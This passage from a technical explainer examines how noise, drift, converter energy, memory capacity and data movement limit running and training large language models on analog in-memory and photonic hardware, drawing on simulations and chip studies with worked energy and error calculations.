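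The converters use about half of the simulated 170 watts, with 53 going to the DACs and 33 to the ADCs, and they take up 56% of the area. Each photonic unit has only four modulators, so each conversion is used for very few multiplications, and the system gets almost none of the benefit that Anderson and colleagues expect from wide arrays. Even if the converters used no power, the system's efficiency would only double, to about 79 billion operations per second per watt. The lasers would still need 20 watts, and the digital logic that converts number formats and helps assemble the results would need another 37.

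## Noise, drift and the accuracy of language models on analog hardware

Rounding in the converters is only one source of error in an analog result. Memory cells hold weights that are slightly wrong and that change over time, and the wires and circuits around them add further errors. Together these errors can severely reduce a language model's accuracy. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulated Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model, on resistive memory with 6-bit converters. The model's average score on four multiple-choice tests fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, barely better than guessing.

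### How each error acts

Programming errors arise because a device never reaches its target conductance exactly, even when the chip reads it after every pulse and corrects it. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, use a formula for the typical error that IBM researchers fitted to their 64-core phase-change chip:

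σ = c₀W_max + c₁|W| + c₂|W|²/W_max + c₃|W|³/W_max²

Here W is the weight and W_max is the largest weight in its column. For weights above 29% of W_max, the four constants are 0.012, 0.245, −0.54 and 0.40. For smaller weights they are 0.014, 0.224, −0.72 and 0.952. The typical error is therefore 1.4% of W_max for a weight of zero, about 4% for a weight of W_max/4, and about 12% for the largest weight. These errors stay the same until the chip writes the devices again.

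Read noise changes from one reading to the next. Devices and circuits produce fluctuations that are strongest at low frequencies, so averaging several readings taken in quick succession removes only part of them.

Drift is a gradual change in conductance after writing, and it is most pronounced in phase-change memory. Devices drift by different amounts, and applying the same correction to every output leaves those differences in place. If every device lost 10% of its conductance, the chip could correct for drift by dividing each output by 0.9.

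Voltage loss along the wires depends on the current. Suppose a row wire supplies 256 cells at 0.1 volts, each cell draws 1 microamp, and each stretch of wire between neighboring cells has a resistance of 0.1 ohms. The last cell then receives about 3.3% less voltage than the first. The currents and the loss change with the activations and weights, so no single correction factor works for every input.

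Crosstalk is leakage from one channel into another, for example through the capacitance between neighboring wires or through light that enters the wrong microring. Meyer and colleagues measured the leakage on their photonic chip and compensated for it when they set the weights.

Temperature affects conductances, amplifiers and optical components. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a noise model built from measurements of hundreds of chips. In that model, noise is four times as large at 100°C as at 25°C.

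Clipping cuts off any signal that exceeds the converter's range. A narrower range gives finer steps but clips more signals, the same trade-off as with Lightmatter's analog gain. Many chips use one range for a whole array, so a few columns with large outputs reduce the precision of all the others.

Calibration can remove errors that repeat. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, Chalas and colleagues at IBM explain that a chip typically measures a scale and an offset for each output and corrects both digitally. This correction doesn't reduce read noise, and it becomes less accurate as the devices drift unless the chip repeats the measurement.

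### Effective bits

Effective bits express all these errors as a single number, the digital precision that would give the same error. Suppose a signal takes values spread evenly between −A and A. Its typical (root-mean-square) size is A/√3. Digital numbers with b bits divide this range into steps of 2A/2ᵇ, and the typical rounding error is the step divided by √12, which equals A/(2ᵇ√3). Dividing the error by the size of the signal gives a relative error ε of 1/2ᵇ, so

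b = log₂(1/ε)

For the Heidelberg photonic processor, the 19.4% error of a single measurement corresponds to log₂(1/0.194) = 2.4 effective bits. The 10.9% error with four measurements corresponds to 3.2 bits, and the error floor of about 3% corresponds to 5.1 bits.

The number of bits equivalent to a given relative error depends somewhat on the signal. Most outputs of a neural network lie close to zero, where digital rounding is large relative to the value. If the range extends to four times the typical size of the signal, the same relative error corresponds to about 1.2 more bits. Published figures that differ by one bit may therefore describe equally good hardware.

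McMahon gives 10 bits as the practical limit for analog computers. At that precision, all errors together must stay below about 0.1%. Stronger signals or repeated readings reduce random noise but not fixed errors. To reach 10 bits, the Heidelberg group would have to set its weights about 30 times more accurately and keep temperature effects, crosstalk and every other fixed error within the same 0.1%.

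In digital circuits, every logic gate restores its output to a full 0 or 1, which removes small disturbances at each step. More precision only requires more gates. An analog signal, however, can validly have any value, so a circuit cannot distinguish a disturbance from the signal.

### Errors across tiles and layers

When a matrix is too large for one array, each output is the sum of partial results from K tiles. Random errors partly cancel in this sum, so their total grows with √K. The partial results vary in sign, and if they are uncorrelated, their sum grows with √K too. The relative error then doesn't depend on the number of tiles. Systematic errors shift every partial result in the same direction, so their total grows with K, and their size relative to the output grows with √K.

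Suppose each tile has a random error of 5% and a systematic error of 0.5%. A Llama 3-8B matrix with 4,096 inputs takes 16 tiles of 256 rows each. The random error of the complete sum is still 5%, but the systematic error rises to 0.5% × √16 = 2%. On a chip with nine inputs, like the Heidelberg processor, the same matrix takes 456 tiles, and the systematic error rises to 10.7%, more than twice the random error.

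Converter errors also add up faster when they are correlated. Chen and colleagues' IMC-CLINIC treats the rounding errors of different converters as uncorrelated, so the sum of K errors is typically about Δ√(K/12), where Δ is the converter's step size. Clipping, however, always moves a value toward the middle of the range. If the clipped activations are mostly positive, the resulting errors can have the same sign across many products and add up without cancelling.

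Errors also pass from layer to layer. McMahon cites a simulation of a network with 60 optical layers in which random noise did no more harm than 8-bit digital arithmetic, but he adds that experiments must confirm such results.

### Hardware-aware training

Hardware-aware training exposes a model to simulated errors until it works well despite them. Büchel and colleagues start from a finished model, because the original training data are usually not available, and proceed in five steps:

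1. The original model generates text by sampling one token after another. Accuracy improved as the amount of text grew from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens, and hardly at all beyond that.
2. A copy of the model processes this text with simulated converters. The software rounds the inputs of each layer to 8 bits within a range that it adjusts during training, and rounds the outputs to 8 bits within a fixed range.
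3. In every forward pass, the software adds new random noise to the weights. The typical size of the noise is 2 to 3% of the largest weight in each column.
4. The software compares the copy's predictions with those of the original and adjusts the weights to bring them closer. For this backward pass it uses the weights without noise and ignores the rounding.
5. After each adjustment, it clips the largest weights in every column.

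Clipping matters because the noise is proportional to the largest weight in the column. If that weight is 0.5 and the noise is 2%, every weight in the column has a typical error of 0.01, which is half the value of a weight of 0.02. Clipping the largest weight to 0.25 halves the error of all the others. The noise added in training also has to change in every pass, because the model would otherwise adapt to one fixed pattern and fail on a chip with a different one.

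Büchel's group applied the method to Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion). The retraining used less than 1% as many tokens as the original training. Under simulated noise based on real hardware, both models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Karfakis and Gupta, who reproduced the setup, give an average score under the same noise of 79.7% for the retrained Phi-3-mini and 72.9% for the original. For Llama-3.2-1B, they give 45.5% for the retrained model and 36.4% for the original.

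Retraining all the weights of a much larger model would take a lot of computation. Training only small additional matrices, called low-rank adapters, takes less. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. The digital model scored 78.9%. The adapted model scored 75.3% with 4% noise, but 67.7% with 6.7% noise, the level used in training. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, go further and train the adapters with noisy analog operations, which also puts noise into the gradients. They report improvements for models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

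### Changing the numbers instead of retraining

Karfakis and Gupta change the numbers that the arrays handle without changing the model's function. Their first step is to subtract the average value of each activation before the analog multiplication. These averages contribute the same amount for every input, so the software can calculate their contribution once and add it digitally. In two of the three models they examined, the averages made up a quarter to a third of the activations' total squared size.

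The second step spreads large values over several columns. Suppose four columns would output 8, 0, 0 and 0, which requires a converter range of at least 8. The software instead stores mixtures of the four columns' weights so that the array produces 4, 4, 4 and −4. These outputs need only half the range, and digital additions and subtractions after conversion recover 8, 0, 0 and 0. Mixing the weights also reduces the largest of them, so each device error has less effect. Mixing the inputs in a similar way helps further, but only within a single tile. When the mixing crossed tile boundaries, it spread a single large input into every tile and increased converter error by 24% in one model and 62% in another.

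With this treatment, the simulated Phi-4's score recovered from 27.0% to 72.2%, 2.2 points below its digital score. The treatment added less than 1% to the total number of operations. On Phi-3-mini, it came within 1.3 points of IBM's retrained model. The gaps remained larger for smaller language models.

These scores apply one day after programming, when the simulated memories had about 4 effective bits. In a separate test, Karfakis and Gupta programmed the arrays once and read them over five days. Image classifiers lost at most 1.7 points, while the language model Qwen3-1.7B lost more. Five days is a short time for a machine in a data center, and rewriting phase-change or resistive arrays is slow, so practical use depends heavily on how well a large model keeps its accuracy over weeks or months.

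Capacitor arrays have exact weights, but their converters can still greatly reduce accuracy. Chen's group simulated four language models with 3 to 8 billion weights on arrays with 512 rows and 9-bit converters. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 71.6% on seven tests in 16-bit arithmetic and 39.7% on the simulated arrays. Clipping the weights and activations reduces the effect of converter rounding by making the sums smaller relative to their numerical steps. A standard search for the best clipping limits raised the average to 56.7%. IMC-CLINIC calculates the limits from a formula that includes converter error, and reached 64.6% after about six minutes of calibration on one GPU. It typically cut the ranges to 50–70% of their original width, which would be very aggressive clipping on a digital chip.

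The four models' final scores were still 4.7 to 13.3 points lower than with 16-bit arithmetic. This loss is too large for most uses, and it suggests that 9-bit conversion isn't enough for these models without further measures, such as the selective 12-bit conversion in SMART-AIMC.

### Keeping sensitive parts digital

Some parts of a model are much more sensitive to noise than others, and a chip can compute those digitally. A mixture-of-experts model suits this approach because most of its weights belong to small subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Chowdhury and colleagues simulated OLMoE, with 7 billion weights, and DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion. In OLMoE, the attention layers contain only 3.9% of the weights. Running only these layers on analog hardware lowered accuracy more than running experts with 81.5% of the weights on it, because every token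 passes through attention.

The method runs attention, other shared parts and the experts with the largest weights on digital hardware. The table shows OLMoE's average accuracy on eight tests with the programming noise of IBM's chip and with 2.5 times that noise. The last column gives estimated tokens per joule relative to a fully digital system.

| Share of weights kept digital | Accuracy, chip's noise | Accuracy, 2.5 times the noise | Relative energy efficiency |
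|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 1 |
| 28.7% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 3.4 |
| 17.0% | 62.4% | 58.6% | 5.9 |
| 5.4% | 62.0% | 56.7% | 12 |
| 0% | 61.1% | 49.7% | 2,270 |

The accuracy results are encouraging, since even the fully analog version lost only about two points at the chip's measured noise. The energy estimates are less encouraging, because moving 5.4% of the weights back to digital hardware recovers one point of accuracy but removes more than 99% of the projected efficiency gain. The remaining twelvefold gain would still be valuable, but it depends mostly on the digital part's efficiency.

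The KV cache is another candidate for partial protection. Feng, Zhou and colleagues considered chips that hold the cache in analog arrays, which must accept new entries throughout a conversation. They simulated nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Noise in the cache raised average perplexity from 11.06 to 33.91. The damage came mainly from noise in the entries for the first token and the most recent ones. Models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is, so an error there affects everything that follows. The most recent tokens matter because they contain the immediate context.

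Keeping the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory reduced average perplexity to 11.95. This protects less than 2% of the cache for a text of 8,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, had a perplexity of 6.87 without noise, 11.20 with noise, and 7.38 with noise and protection. Noise raised perplexity far more in small models, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 80.98 without protection. At the noise level for 100°C, Qwen3-8B solved 42.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with an unprotected cache and 80.2% with a protected one.

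### Diffusion models on a flash cluster

Ordinary language models can't revise a token after generating it, so if noise causes a wrong word early in an answer, that word becomes part of the context for every later one. Diffusion language models instead start with an answer full of blanks and fill it in over many rounds, beginning with the positions where they are most confident. They can leave uncertain words until more of the surrounding text is known.

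*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes diffusion models more tolerant of noise. It used a cluster of 16 chips with 28-nanometer flash memory for the matrix products with fixed weights, and ordinary digital hardware for everything else. The effective noise was 0.15, meaning a weight was typically off by 15% of its value. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while that of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model of the same size, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%.

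Feng's group then estimated how much noise each model can tolerate before its quality falls by 2%. The diffusion model tolerated 1.4 times as much as the ordinary one at 45 million weights, about twice as much at 125 million, and 3 times as much at 8 billion. The two smaller comparisons are more reliable because the models in each pair had the same size and matching training, whereas the 8-billion-weight models, LLaDA and Llama 3, differ in their training data and received different prompts. The thresholds are provisional. Noise on the actual cluster far exceeded those of both 8-billion-weight models, which were only 0.03 for Llama 3 and 0.09 for LLaDA.

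More rounds made LLaDA more robust to noise. Noise cut its score by 40% with 64 rounds and by 4% with 512, but the energy for each answer rose almost eightfold. The improvement apparently comes from choosing words later, not from averaging noise over many rounds. Drawing new noise in each round had no consistent advantage over keeping the same noise throughout. Forcing the small models to choose a word early, however, made later errors much more common.

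### Simulation, silicon and frontier size

Only small language models have run mainly on analog chips. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, An Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues (2025) stored the 7.1 million weights of ALBERT, a model for analyzing text, on 28.3 million phase-change devices. The weights fit on one chip because all 12 of ALBERT's layers share them. The model's average score on seven tasks was 1.8% below the digital reference. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) ran a speech recognition network with 45 million weights on more than 140 million devices across five chips, without retraining it for the hardware.

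| Work | Largest language model | Where the analog arithmetic took place |
|---|---|---|
| An Chen and colleagues | ALBERT, 7.1 million weights | phase-change chip |
| Feng, Ye and colleagues | LLaDA and Llama 3, 8 billion | flash chips for fixed-weight products |
| Büchel and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | simulation |
| Chen and colleagues (IMC-CLINIC) | Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, 8 billion | simulation |
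| Karfakis and Gupta | Phi-4, 14 billion | simulation |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | DeepSeekMoE, 16 billion | simulation with noise fitted to a chip |
| Feng, Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, 32 billion | simulation with noise fitted to chips |

The flash cluster provides the best hardware evidence at a useful model size, although Feng, Ye and colleagues caution against concluding that the complete model ran on the chips. The largest models now have trillions of weights. A model with one trillion weights is about 30 times as large as the largest model in these simulations and about 140,000 times as large as ALBERT.

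Larger models generally tolerated noise better than small ones in both Karfakis and Gupta's study and the KV cache study, so size alone may not be the main obstacle. The kind of test is a greater concern, because most of the accuracies come from multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank the right answer above a few others. Under IBM's formula, a weight a quarter as large as its column's maximum has an error of about 16% of its own value, which is close to the noise on the flash cluster. OLMoE lost two points on multiple-choice questions with IBM's noise, while Llama 3 lost almost 24 points on mathematics problems with the flash cluster's noise. The models and hardware differ, but errors in the weights have many more chances to cause a mistake in a written solution than in a multiple-choice answer.

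Frontier models write much longer answers than GSM8K requires. If noise caused a mistake in one of every 1,000 tokens and the model could correct none of them, a 1,000-token answer would have a 37% chance of being free of mistakes, and a 10,000-token answer would have almost no chance. Models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but multiple-choice scores give little idea of how often they would do so.

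### The comparison with 4-bit digital models

Supporters of analog hardware can argue that a few effective bits should be enough, because digital models also run with 4-bit weights. The errors are similar in size. Rounding weights to 16 evenly spaced levels between −W_max and W_max gives a typical error of 3.8% of W_max, while IBM's formula for analog hardware gives 3 to 4% of W_max for weights between a tenth and a quarter of W_max.

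Errors from rounding a digital model's weights are known in advance, so software can compensate for them. If rounding one weight up makes an output too large, the software can round another down. Every chip will hold the same weights, so the developer can test the same model that customers will use. Analog programming errors appear only when the weights are written to a chip, and they differ from chip to chip. Software could measure a chip and compensate for its errors, but drift and read noise would still change the result.

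Büchel and colleagues found that models trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding did not become robust enough to analog noise, because they had adapted to one particular set of errors. Models trained with random noise, however, also performed well after rounding for digital chips. The digital formats have the further advantage that fewer numbers share each scale factor. NVFP4 has one for every 16 numbers, while Karfakis and Gupta's standard array has one for all 512 × 512 weights.

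Variation between chips seems manageable if only average scores matter. Karfakis and Gupta's scores typically varied by 0.5 points for Phi-3-mini and 1.5 points for Llama-3.2-1B across ten sets of random errors. But individual answers can change even when the average stays the same, so an operator who has tested a model on one chip cannot assume it will answer every question the same way on another.

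The reply is stronger for capacitor arrays because their weights are exact and their converter rounding is largely repeatable, so software can account for it much as it does for 4-bit formats. Their loss of accuracy depends mainly on how much energy the design uses for conversion.

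## Memory capacity and data movement that faster multiplication leaves untouched

Even a perfectly accurate analog multiplier saves only the energy that a digital chip spends on multiplying. Fetching the numbers takes as much energy as before, unless the new hardware also changes where they are stored.

### Amdahl's law for energy

Suppose multiplication takes a share f of a system's energy and becomes k times cheaper. The total falls from 1 to (1 − f) + f/k, so the efficiency of the whole system improves by a factor of

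1/((1 − f) + f/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer designers usually apply to speed. If multiplication uses half the system's energy (f = 0.5), a tenfold better multiplier improves the system 1.82 times and a thousandfold better one 1.998 times, and the gain can never exceed 2. The system can improve tenfold only if multiplication uses more than 90% of the energy at the start.

In Lightmatter's post, Harris uses this reasoning against carbon nanotube transistors, a rival technology. He expects them to at most double efficiency, because the wires between them use about half the energy. He accepts that the same limit applies to photonics, and writes that data transfer would constrain efficiency even if computing took almost no energy.

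The law also explains why the projected gain for the language model OLMoE fell from 2,270-fold to 12-fold when Chowdhury and colleagues moved 5.4% of its weights back to digital hardware. They estimate that a fully digital system uses 94.8 millijoules per token. The digital part of the mixed system uses 8.0 millijoules, or 8.5% of that, which limits the gain to 1/0.085, or about 11.8-fold, close to their estimate of 11.7-fold. The mixed system's analog arrays hold almost 95% of the weights but use only 0.4% of its energy, so improving them would save almost no energy.

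### Reading a model with 70 billion weights

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 280 billion bits, or 35 gigabytes. During decode for a single user, the chip reads all of these bits for every token. If reading each bit from high-bandwidth memory (the stacks of memory chips beside a GPU) takes 4 picojoules, reading the model once takes 1.12 joules. The 4-picojoule assumption favors the GPU, since the A100 figure given earlier, 105 picojoules per byte, is about 13 picojoules per bit.

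One token requires 70 billion MACs. The 28-nanometer digital multiplier from the comparison with capacitor arrays uses about 390 femtojoules for an 8-bit MAC, so a 4-bit MAC should take about a quarter of that, or 98 femtojoules. The arithmetic for one token then takes 6.9 millijoules, about 160 times less than the memory read, even with a multiplier made in an old process.

If 256 requests share each memory read, the read energy per token falls to 4.4 millijoules, while the arithmetic per token stays the same. Multiplication then takes 61% of the energy, and eliminating that energy would improve efficiency by a factor of 2.6.

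However, the requests cannot share a KV cache. Suppose the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 eight-bit numbers per layer for each earlier token. After 10,000 tokens, one user's cache holds 13 billion bits, and reading it takes 52 millijoules for every new token.

| Energy per token | One request | 256 requests | 256 requests with 10,000 earlier tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 1,120 mJ | 4.4 mJ | 4.4 mJ |
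| Reading the KV cache | left out | left out | 52 mJ |
| Multiplying by the weights | 6.9 mJ | 6.9 mJ | 6.9 mJ |
| Largest gain from free multiplication | 1.01 times | 2.6 times | 1.1 times |

The caches also need space. For 256 users they fill about 420 gigabytes, 12 times as much as the weights.

Faster multiplication would not shorten the wait for a single user either. At the H200's memory bandwidth, reading the 35 gigabytes once takes at least 7.3 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 137 tokens per second.

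### Keeping the weights in place

Analog in-memory computing can avoid the largest item in the first column of the table by keeping the weights in place and moving only the activations, which are far fewer. One of the 4,096 by 14,336 matrices in Llama 3-8B holds 235 million bits at 4 bits per weight. Its inputs and outputs total 18,432 numbers, or about 147,000 bits at 8 bits each, so moving them instead of the weights cuts the traffic 1,600-fold.

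The drawback is the chip area required, because every weight needs its own place in an array that can compute. TetraMem, which develops resistive-memory chips, recently finished designing its MLX300 and sent it for manufacture. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the chip is designed to hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights and that the company is aiming for 50 to 80 TOPS/W. The Llama matrix above would just fit on one chip. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 1,100 chips, and one with a trillion weights about 15,600. Four H200 GPUs, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could store the same trillion weights.

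TetraMem designed the chip for audio, vision and small language models, so nobody is proposing to build such a machine from it. But other companies' chips have the same problem. At the density of IBM's phase-change chip, about 21 square micrometers per weight, a trillion weights would cover 21 square meters of silicon, or about 300 standard wafers. The cells themselves could be much smaller. Four of the one-bit resistive cells from the 2024 memory described earlier take up 0.1 square micrometers, so using four per weight would reduce the total to 0.1 square meters.

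Most of that difference comes from the circuits around the cells. *Area-Efficient In-Memory Computing for Mixture-of-Experts via Multiplexing and Caching* (2026) also attributes a large overhead to them, especially to the ADCs. Sharing these circuits among more cells saves area, but fewer cells can then compute at the same time.

Denser cells would help too. *MXFormer* (2026) proposes storing weights as charge trapped in transistors, much as flash memory does, which would fit up to hundreds of millions of weights on a chip. At 500 million per chip, a trillion weights would still need 2,000 chips. The design has 12 transformer blocks in a row and suits a fixed model that handles short texts.

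A machine of this kind also needs many users to keep it busy. A token passes through the layers one after another, so with a single user, only one layer's arrays are active at a time. Idle arrays of non-volatile memory use little energy, but the operator has still paid for them. A GPU uses the same multipliers for every layer and needs only cheap, dense memory to hold the weights that are not in use.

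Changing the model also takes time. At the 56 microseconds per cell that Wan and colleagues estimated for NeuRRAM, writing 64 million cells one by one would take about an hour. An operator could write all the chips in parallel, so this delay is acceptable if the model changes every few weeks. It is too long for switching models between requests, which a data center with GPUs can do.

### Stacked arrays and mixture-of-experts models

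Manufacturers could save area by stacking memory cells in many layers, but if the layers share one set of converters, only one layer can compute at a time. Suppose a stack has 64 layers with one matrix in each. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, needs 64 steps per token. A mixture-of-experts model that stores one expert in each layer and sends each token to 8 experts needs only 8.

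*Efficient scaling of large language models...*, published by Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues at IBM in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025, examined this combination by simulating dense and mixture-of-experts models on an abstract system with stacked non-volatile memory. The mixture-of-experts models scaled better and still performed well with typical analog noise. Since both kinds of model ran on the same hypothetical hardware, the comparison shows which models suit stacked arrays, but not whether anyone can build the arrays or whether they would outperform a GPU.

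Chowdhury and colleagues took the energy and delay of each analog operation from that study for their estimates of OLMoE. Their digital baseline is an A100, a GPU from 2020, drawing its full 400 watts and processing 32 requests at once. At that batch size the GPU spends most of its time waiting for memory, so a larger batch would reduce its energy per token. The fully analog system, for which they project a 2,270-fold energy saving, does not benefit from larger batches. In their model it generates 768 tokens per second, less than a fifth of the GPU's 4,220.

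Large mixture-of-experts models also make it harder to keep every weight in place. The IBM Research talk *Tile efficiency is not system efficiency* raises this as an open issue. According to its abstract, analog tiles benefit a whole system only if digital cores surround them and a fast, reconfigurable network delivers activations where and when they are needed.

Traffic in a mixture-of-experts network is irregular. The experts that a token needs depend on the input, and the model has to wait for the slowest of them before it can combine their outputs (Dhingra, Pal and colleagues, 2026). *ThAME* proposes stacking two kinds of memory chips in one package, one using ferroelectric transistors, which keep their contents without power, and the other using DRAM, which is easy to rewrite. The paper reports up to 9.8 times the energy efficiency and up to 15.7 times the speed of earlier designs, though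 these are best cases for a proposed architecture, not measurements of a built machine.

### Photonic cores and reloading

The components of photonic processors are so large that a core holds only thousands of weights, and the processor has to replace them repeatedly as it works through a model. Lightmatter's four cores hold 65,536 weights in total, so one pass through 70 billion weights takes about 1.07 million loads. To finish in the 7.3 milliseconds that an H200 needs to read the weights, the processor would have to replace all its weights every 6.8 nanoseconds, or about every three cycles at 500 megahertz. It would also need as much memory bandwidth as the GPU.

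Few groups publish measured reload times. The Heidelberg processor takes 62 milliseconds to load its 27 weights, but this is mostly due to slow control electronics, so it is weak evidence of how quickly photonic hardware could load weights. Lightmatter's post gives no reload time.

The effect of a reload depends on how much work the core does between loads. Suppose heaters set the weights and need 10 microseconds to settle, while the core processes one vector every 2 nanoseconds. The core must then apply each set of weights to 5,000 vectors to spend half its time computing. A prompt of 5,000 tokens provides enough work. Decoding for 256 users provides only 256 vectors per load, so the core computes for about half a microsecond, then waits for 10, and is busy only 5% of the time. Other cores could compute during the wait, but it would take about 20 spares to keep one core computing at all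 times.

Faster modulators can remove most of this delay. The homodyne processor described earlier streams its weights in as pulses of light, so it doesn't have to wait for anything to settle. But the weights still come from electronic memory. At 4 picojoules per bit, reading a 4-bit weight takes 16 picojoules, or 62.5 femtojoules per MAC when 256 users share it. That is more than the 49 femtojoules of light per MAC in Lightmatter's processor. EnCharge's capacitor arrays also load weights from elsewhere, which takes the same energy.

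Photonics researchers recognize the problem. *What is next for LLMs?* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that photonic systems could be orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than electronic processors, but only with breakthroughs in memory, especially for long texts. Harris describes developing a scalable successor to DRAM as a challenge with no clear practical solution.

### Why attention is harder than fixed layers

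In the attention step, a language model compares the newest token with all earlier ones. It multiplies the new token's query, a short list of numbers, by every key in the KV cache to get a score for each earlier token. It then adds up the cached values, giving those with higher scores more weight.

Both steps are matrix-vector products, so an analog array could in principle perform them. But the matrices are the KV cache, which grows with every token, so the chip has to keep writing while the model runs. In an ordinary layer, according to *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*, the chip writes the weights once and then only reads them.

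Slow memories are poorly suited to this. IBM's phase-change chip can take about 27 microseconds to write 32 devices. With two devices per number, storing one token's 2,048 numbers for a single layer of the example model takes 3.5 milliseconds. A small digital buffer could hold the newest tokens during the writing, so the user might not notice the delay during decoding. But a 5,000-token prompt would take 17 seconds to store, even if each layer had its own chip.

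Wear is another obstacle. Suppose the arrays have room for 10,000 tokens and the model adds 100 tokens per second, replacing the oldest ones. The chip then rewrites each cell every 100 seconds. Cells that endure 10,000 cycles, the figure for the 2024 resistive memory, would wear out in 12 days. Cells that endure a billion cycles would last thousands of years at this rate, so the problem could disappear if manufacturers achieved that endurance in large arrays.

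Most current designs, including *MXFormer* and SMART-AIMC, leave attention to digital circuits. In SMART-AIMC, Chen and colleagues justify this not only by the changing matrices but also because the sums in attention are relatively short when the chip processes it in blocks, so each conversion covers fewer multiplications. Their sevenfold energy saving therefore applies only to the fixed layers. As a conversation gets longer, attention takes up more of the energy, and the saving for the whole model shrinks.

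### Attention in gain cells

A different kind of memory, the gain cell, might make analog attention practical. A gain cell stores a voltage on a capacitor, as DRAM does, but a separate transistor reads it without draining the charge. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) presents an attention circuit designed with these cells. The circuit can write a cell in 10 nanoseconds, and the cell endures frequent rewriting.

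For each new token, the circuit works as follows:

1. It writes the token's key into one array and its value into another. Both arrays have room for 1,024 tokens, and the new entries replace the oldest.
2. It sends the query into the key array as pulses of up to 15 nanoseconds, where a longer pulse represents a larger number. The currents from the cells add up to one score per stored token.
3. Analog circuits turn each positive score into a new pulse, whose length grows with the score up to a maximum. Negative scores produce no pulse.
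4. These pulses go into the value array, and counters measure the length of the resulting output pulses to produce digital numbers.

The scores never become digital numbers, so the circuit avoids the ADCs that use so much energy in other designs. Ordinary attention divides each score's contribution by a sum over all tokens. That sum would need connections across the whole circuit, so the model was changed to use the pulse rule in step 3 instead. Precision is low, with 4 bits for queries, 3 bits for keys and values, and 5 bits for outputs.

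The researchers adapted GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million weights, to these conditions and trained it further. In simulation, the adapted model averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0% for the public GPT-2. A version with 1.5 billion weights averaged 51.7%, compared with 55.1% for the public model of that size. An ordinary model that the researchers trained with the same setup scored 50.2%, so they attribute the gap to less training rather than to the hardware.

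#### What the energy comparison measures

Leroux and colleagues calculated a delay of 65 nanoseconds and an energy of 6.1 nanojoules per token for one attention head, one of 12 units that work in parallel in each layer of GPT-2. They did not build the circuit, but simulated circuits with 64 by 64 cells in a 28-nanometer process and multiplied the results by 16 to cover the full window of 1,024 tokens. The design would be 100 times as fast as an Nvidia H100 GPU and use 70,000 times less energy, based on their measurements of the GPU.

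The GPU measurement covered only attention and excluded the GPU's idle power, which is reasonable for comparing attention alone. The baseline is weak because the task was so small. The ratio implies that the H100 used about 5 millijoules per token for 12 heads. Their keys and values amount to 1.6 million numbers, or 25 million bits at 16 bits each, and reading them at 4 picojoules per bit takes only 0.1 millijoules. Most of the measured energy therefore went into running a chip much larger than the task needed. The advantage would be about 1,400-fold over a GPU that used energy only to read the cache. That would still be very large, though part of it comes from storing 3-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

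Amdahl's law also applies inside the circuit. Digital control and routing use 4 of the 6.1 nanojoules, while the analog arrays and their pulse circuits use only 1.8. Eliminating the arrays' energy use entirely would therefore reduce the total by a factor of only about 1.4. The estimate also leaves out all the fixed layers. The researchers say that large savings for a complete model require improving every part of it.

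#### Scaling up the cache

Area is a more serious obstacle for large models. One head takes up 0.5 square millimeters and stores about 131,000 numbers. In the earlier example, one user's KV cache for 10,000 tokens holds 1.6 billion numbers. At the same density it would cover 6,250 square millimeters, more than the area of seven of the largest chips that standard lithography can print, and 256 users would need about 1.6 square meters. Stacking 12 layers of smaller cells could shrink one head's arrays to 0.003 square millimeters, but that figure excludes the digital control circuits.

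The stored charge also leaks away, falling by 63% in 5 milliseconds in the simulated silicon cells. If every layer takes 65 nanoseconds, the charge lasts long enough, because GPT-2's 12 layers would produce 1,024 tokens in less than a millisecond. But the fixed layers take time too. In a model that needed 7.3 milliseconds per token, like the 70-billion-weight model on an H200, silicon cells would lose about three quarters of their charge between one token and the next. Cells with oxide-semiconductor transistors can hold their charge for several seconds, long enough for several hundred tokens at that speed. For longer texts, the chip would have to keep refreshing the cache, which would use energy to move data that the design was supposed to leave in place.

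## Training models on analog and optical hardware

A chip that only runs a model can keep its weights fixed, but training changes every weight repeatedly, usually by a tiny amount. Analog memory is difficult to adjust in such small, exact steps.

### What training adds

Training requires three matrix products per layer. The first is the forward pass, which is the same as in inference. The second is the backward pass, which multiplies the errors at the layer's outputs by the same weights, with rows and columns swapped, to find the errors at its inputs. A memory array can compute both, because the chip can either drive the rows and read the columns or do the reverse. The third product multiplies every output error by every activation to give the gradient, which determines how far each weight should move. This product doesn't use the stored weights, so having them in an array doesn't help compute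 it.

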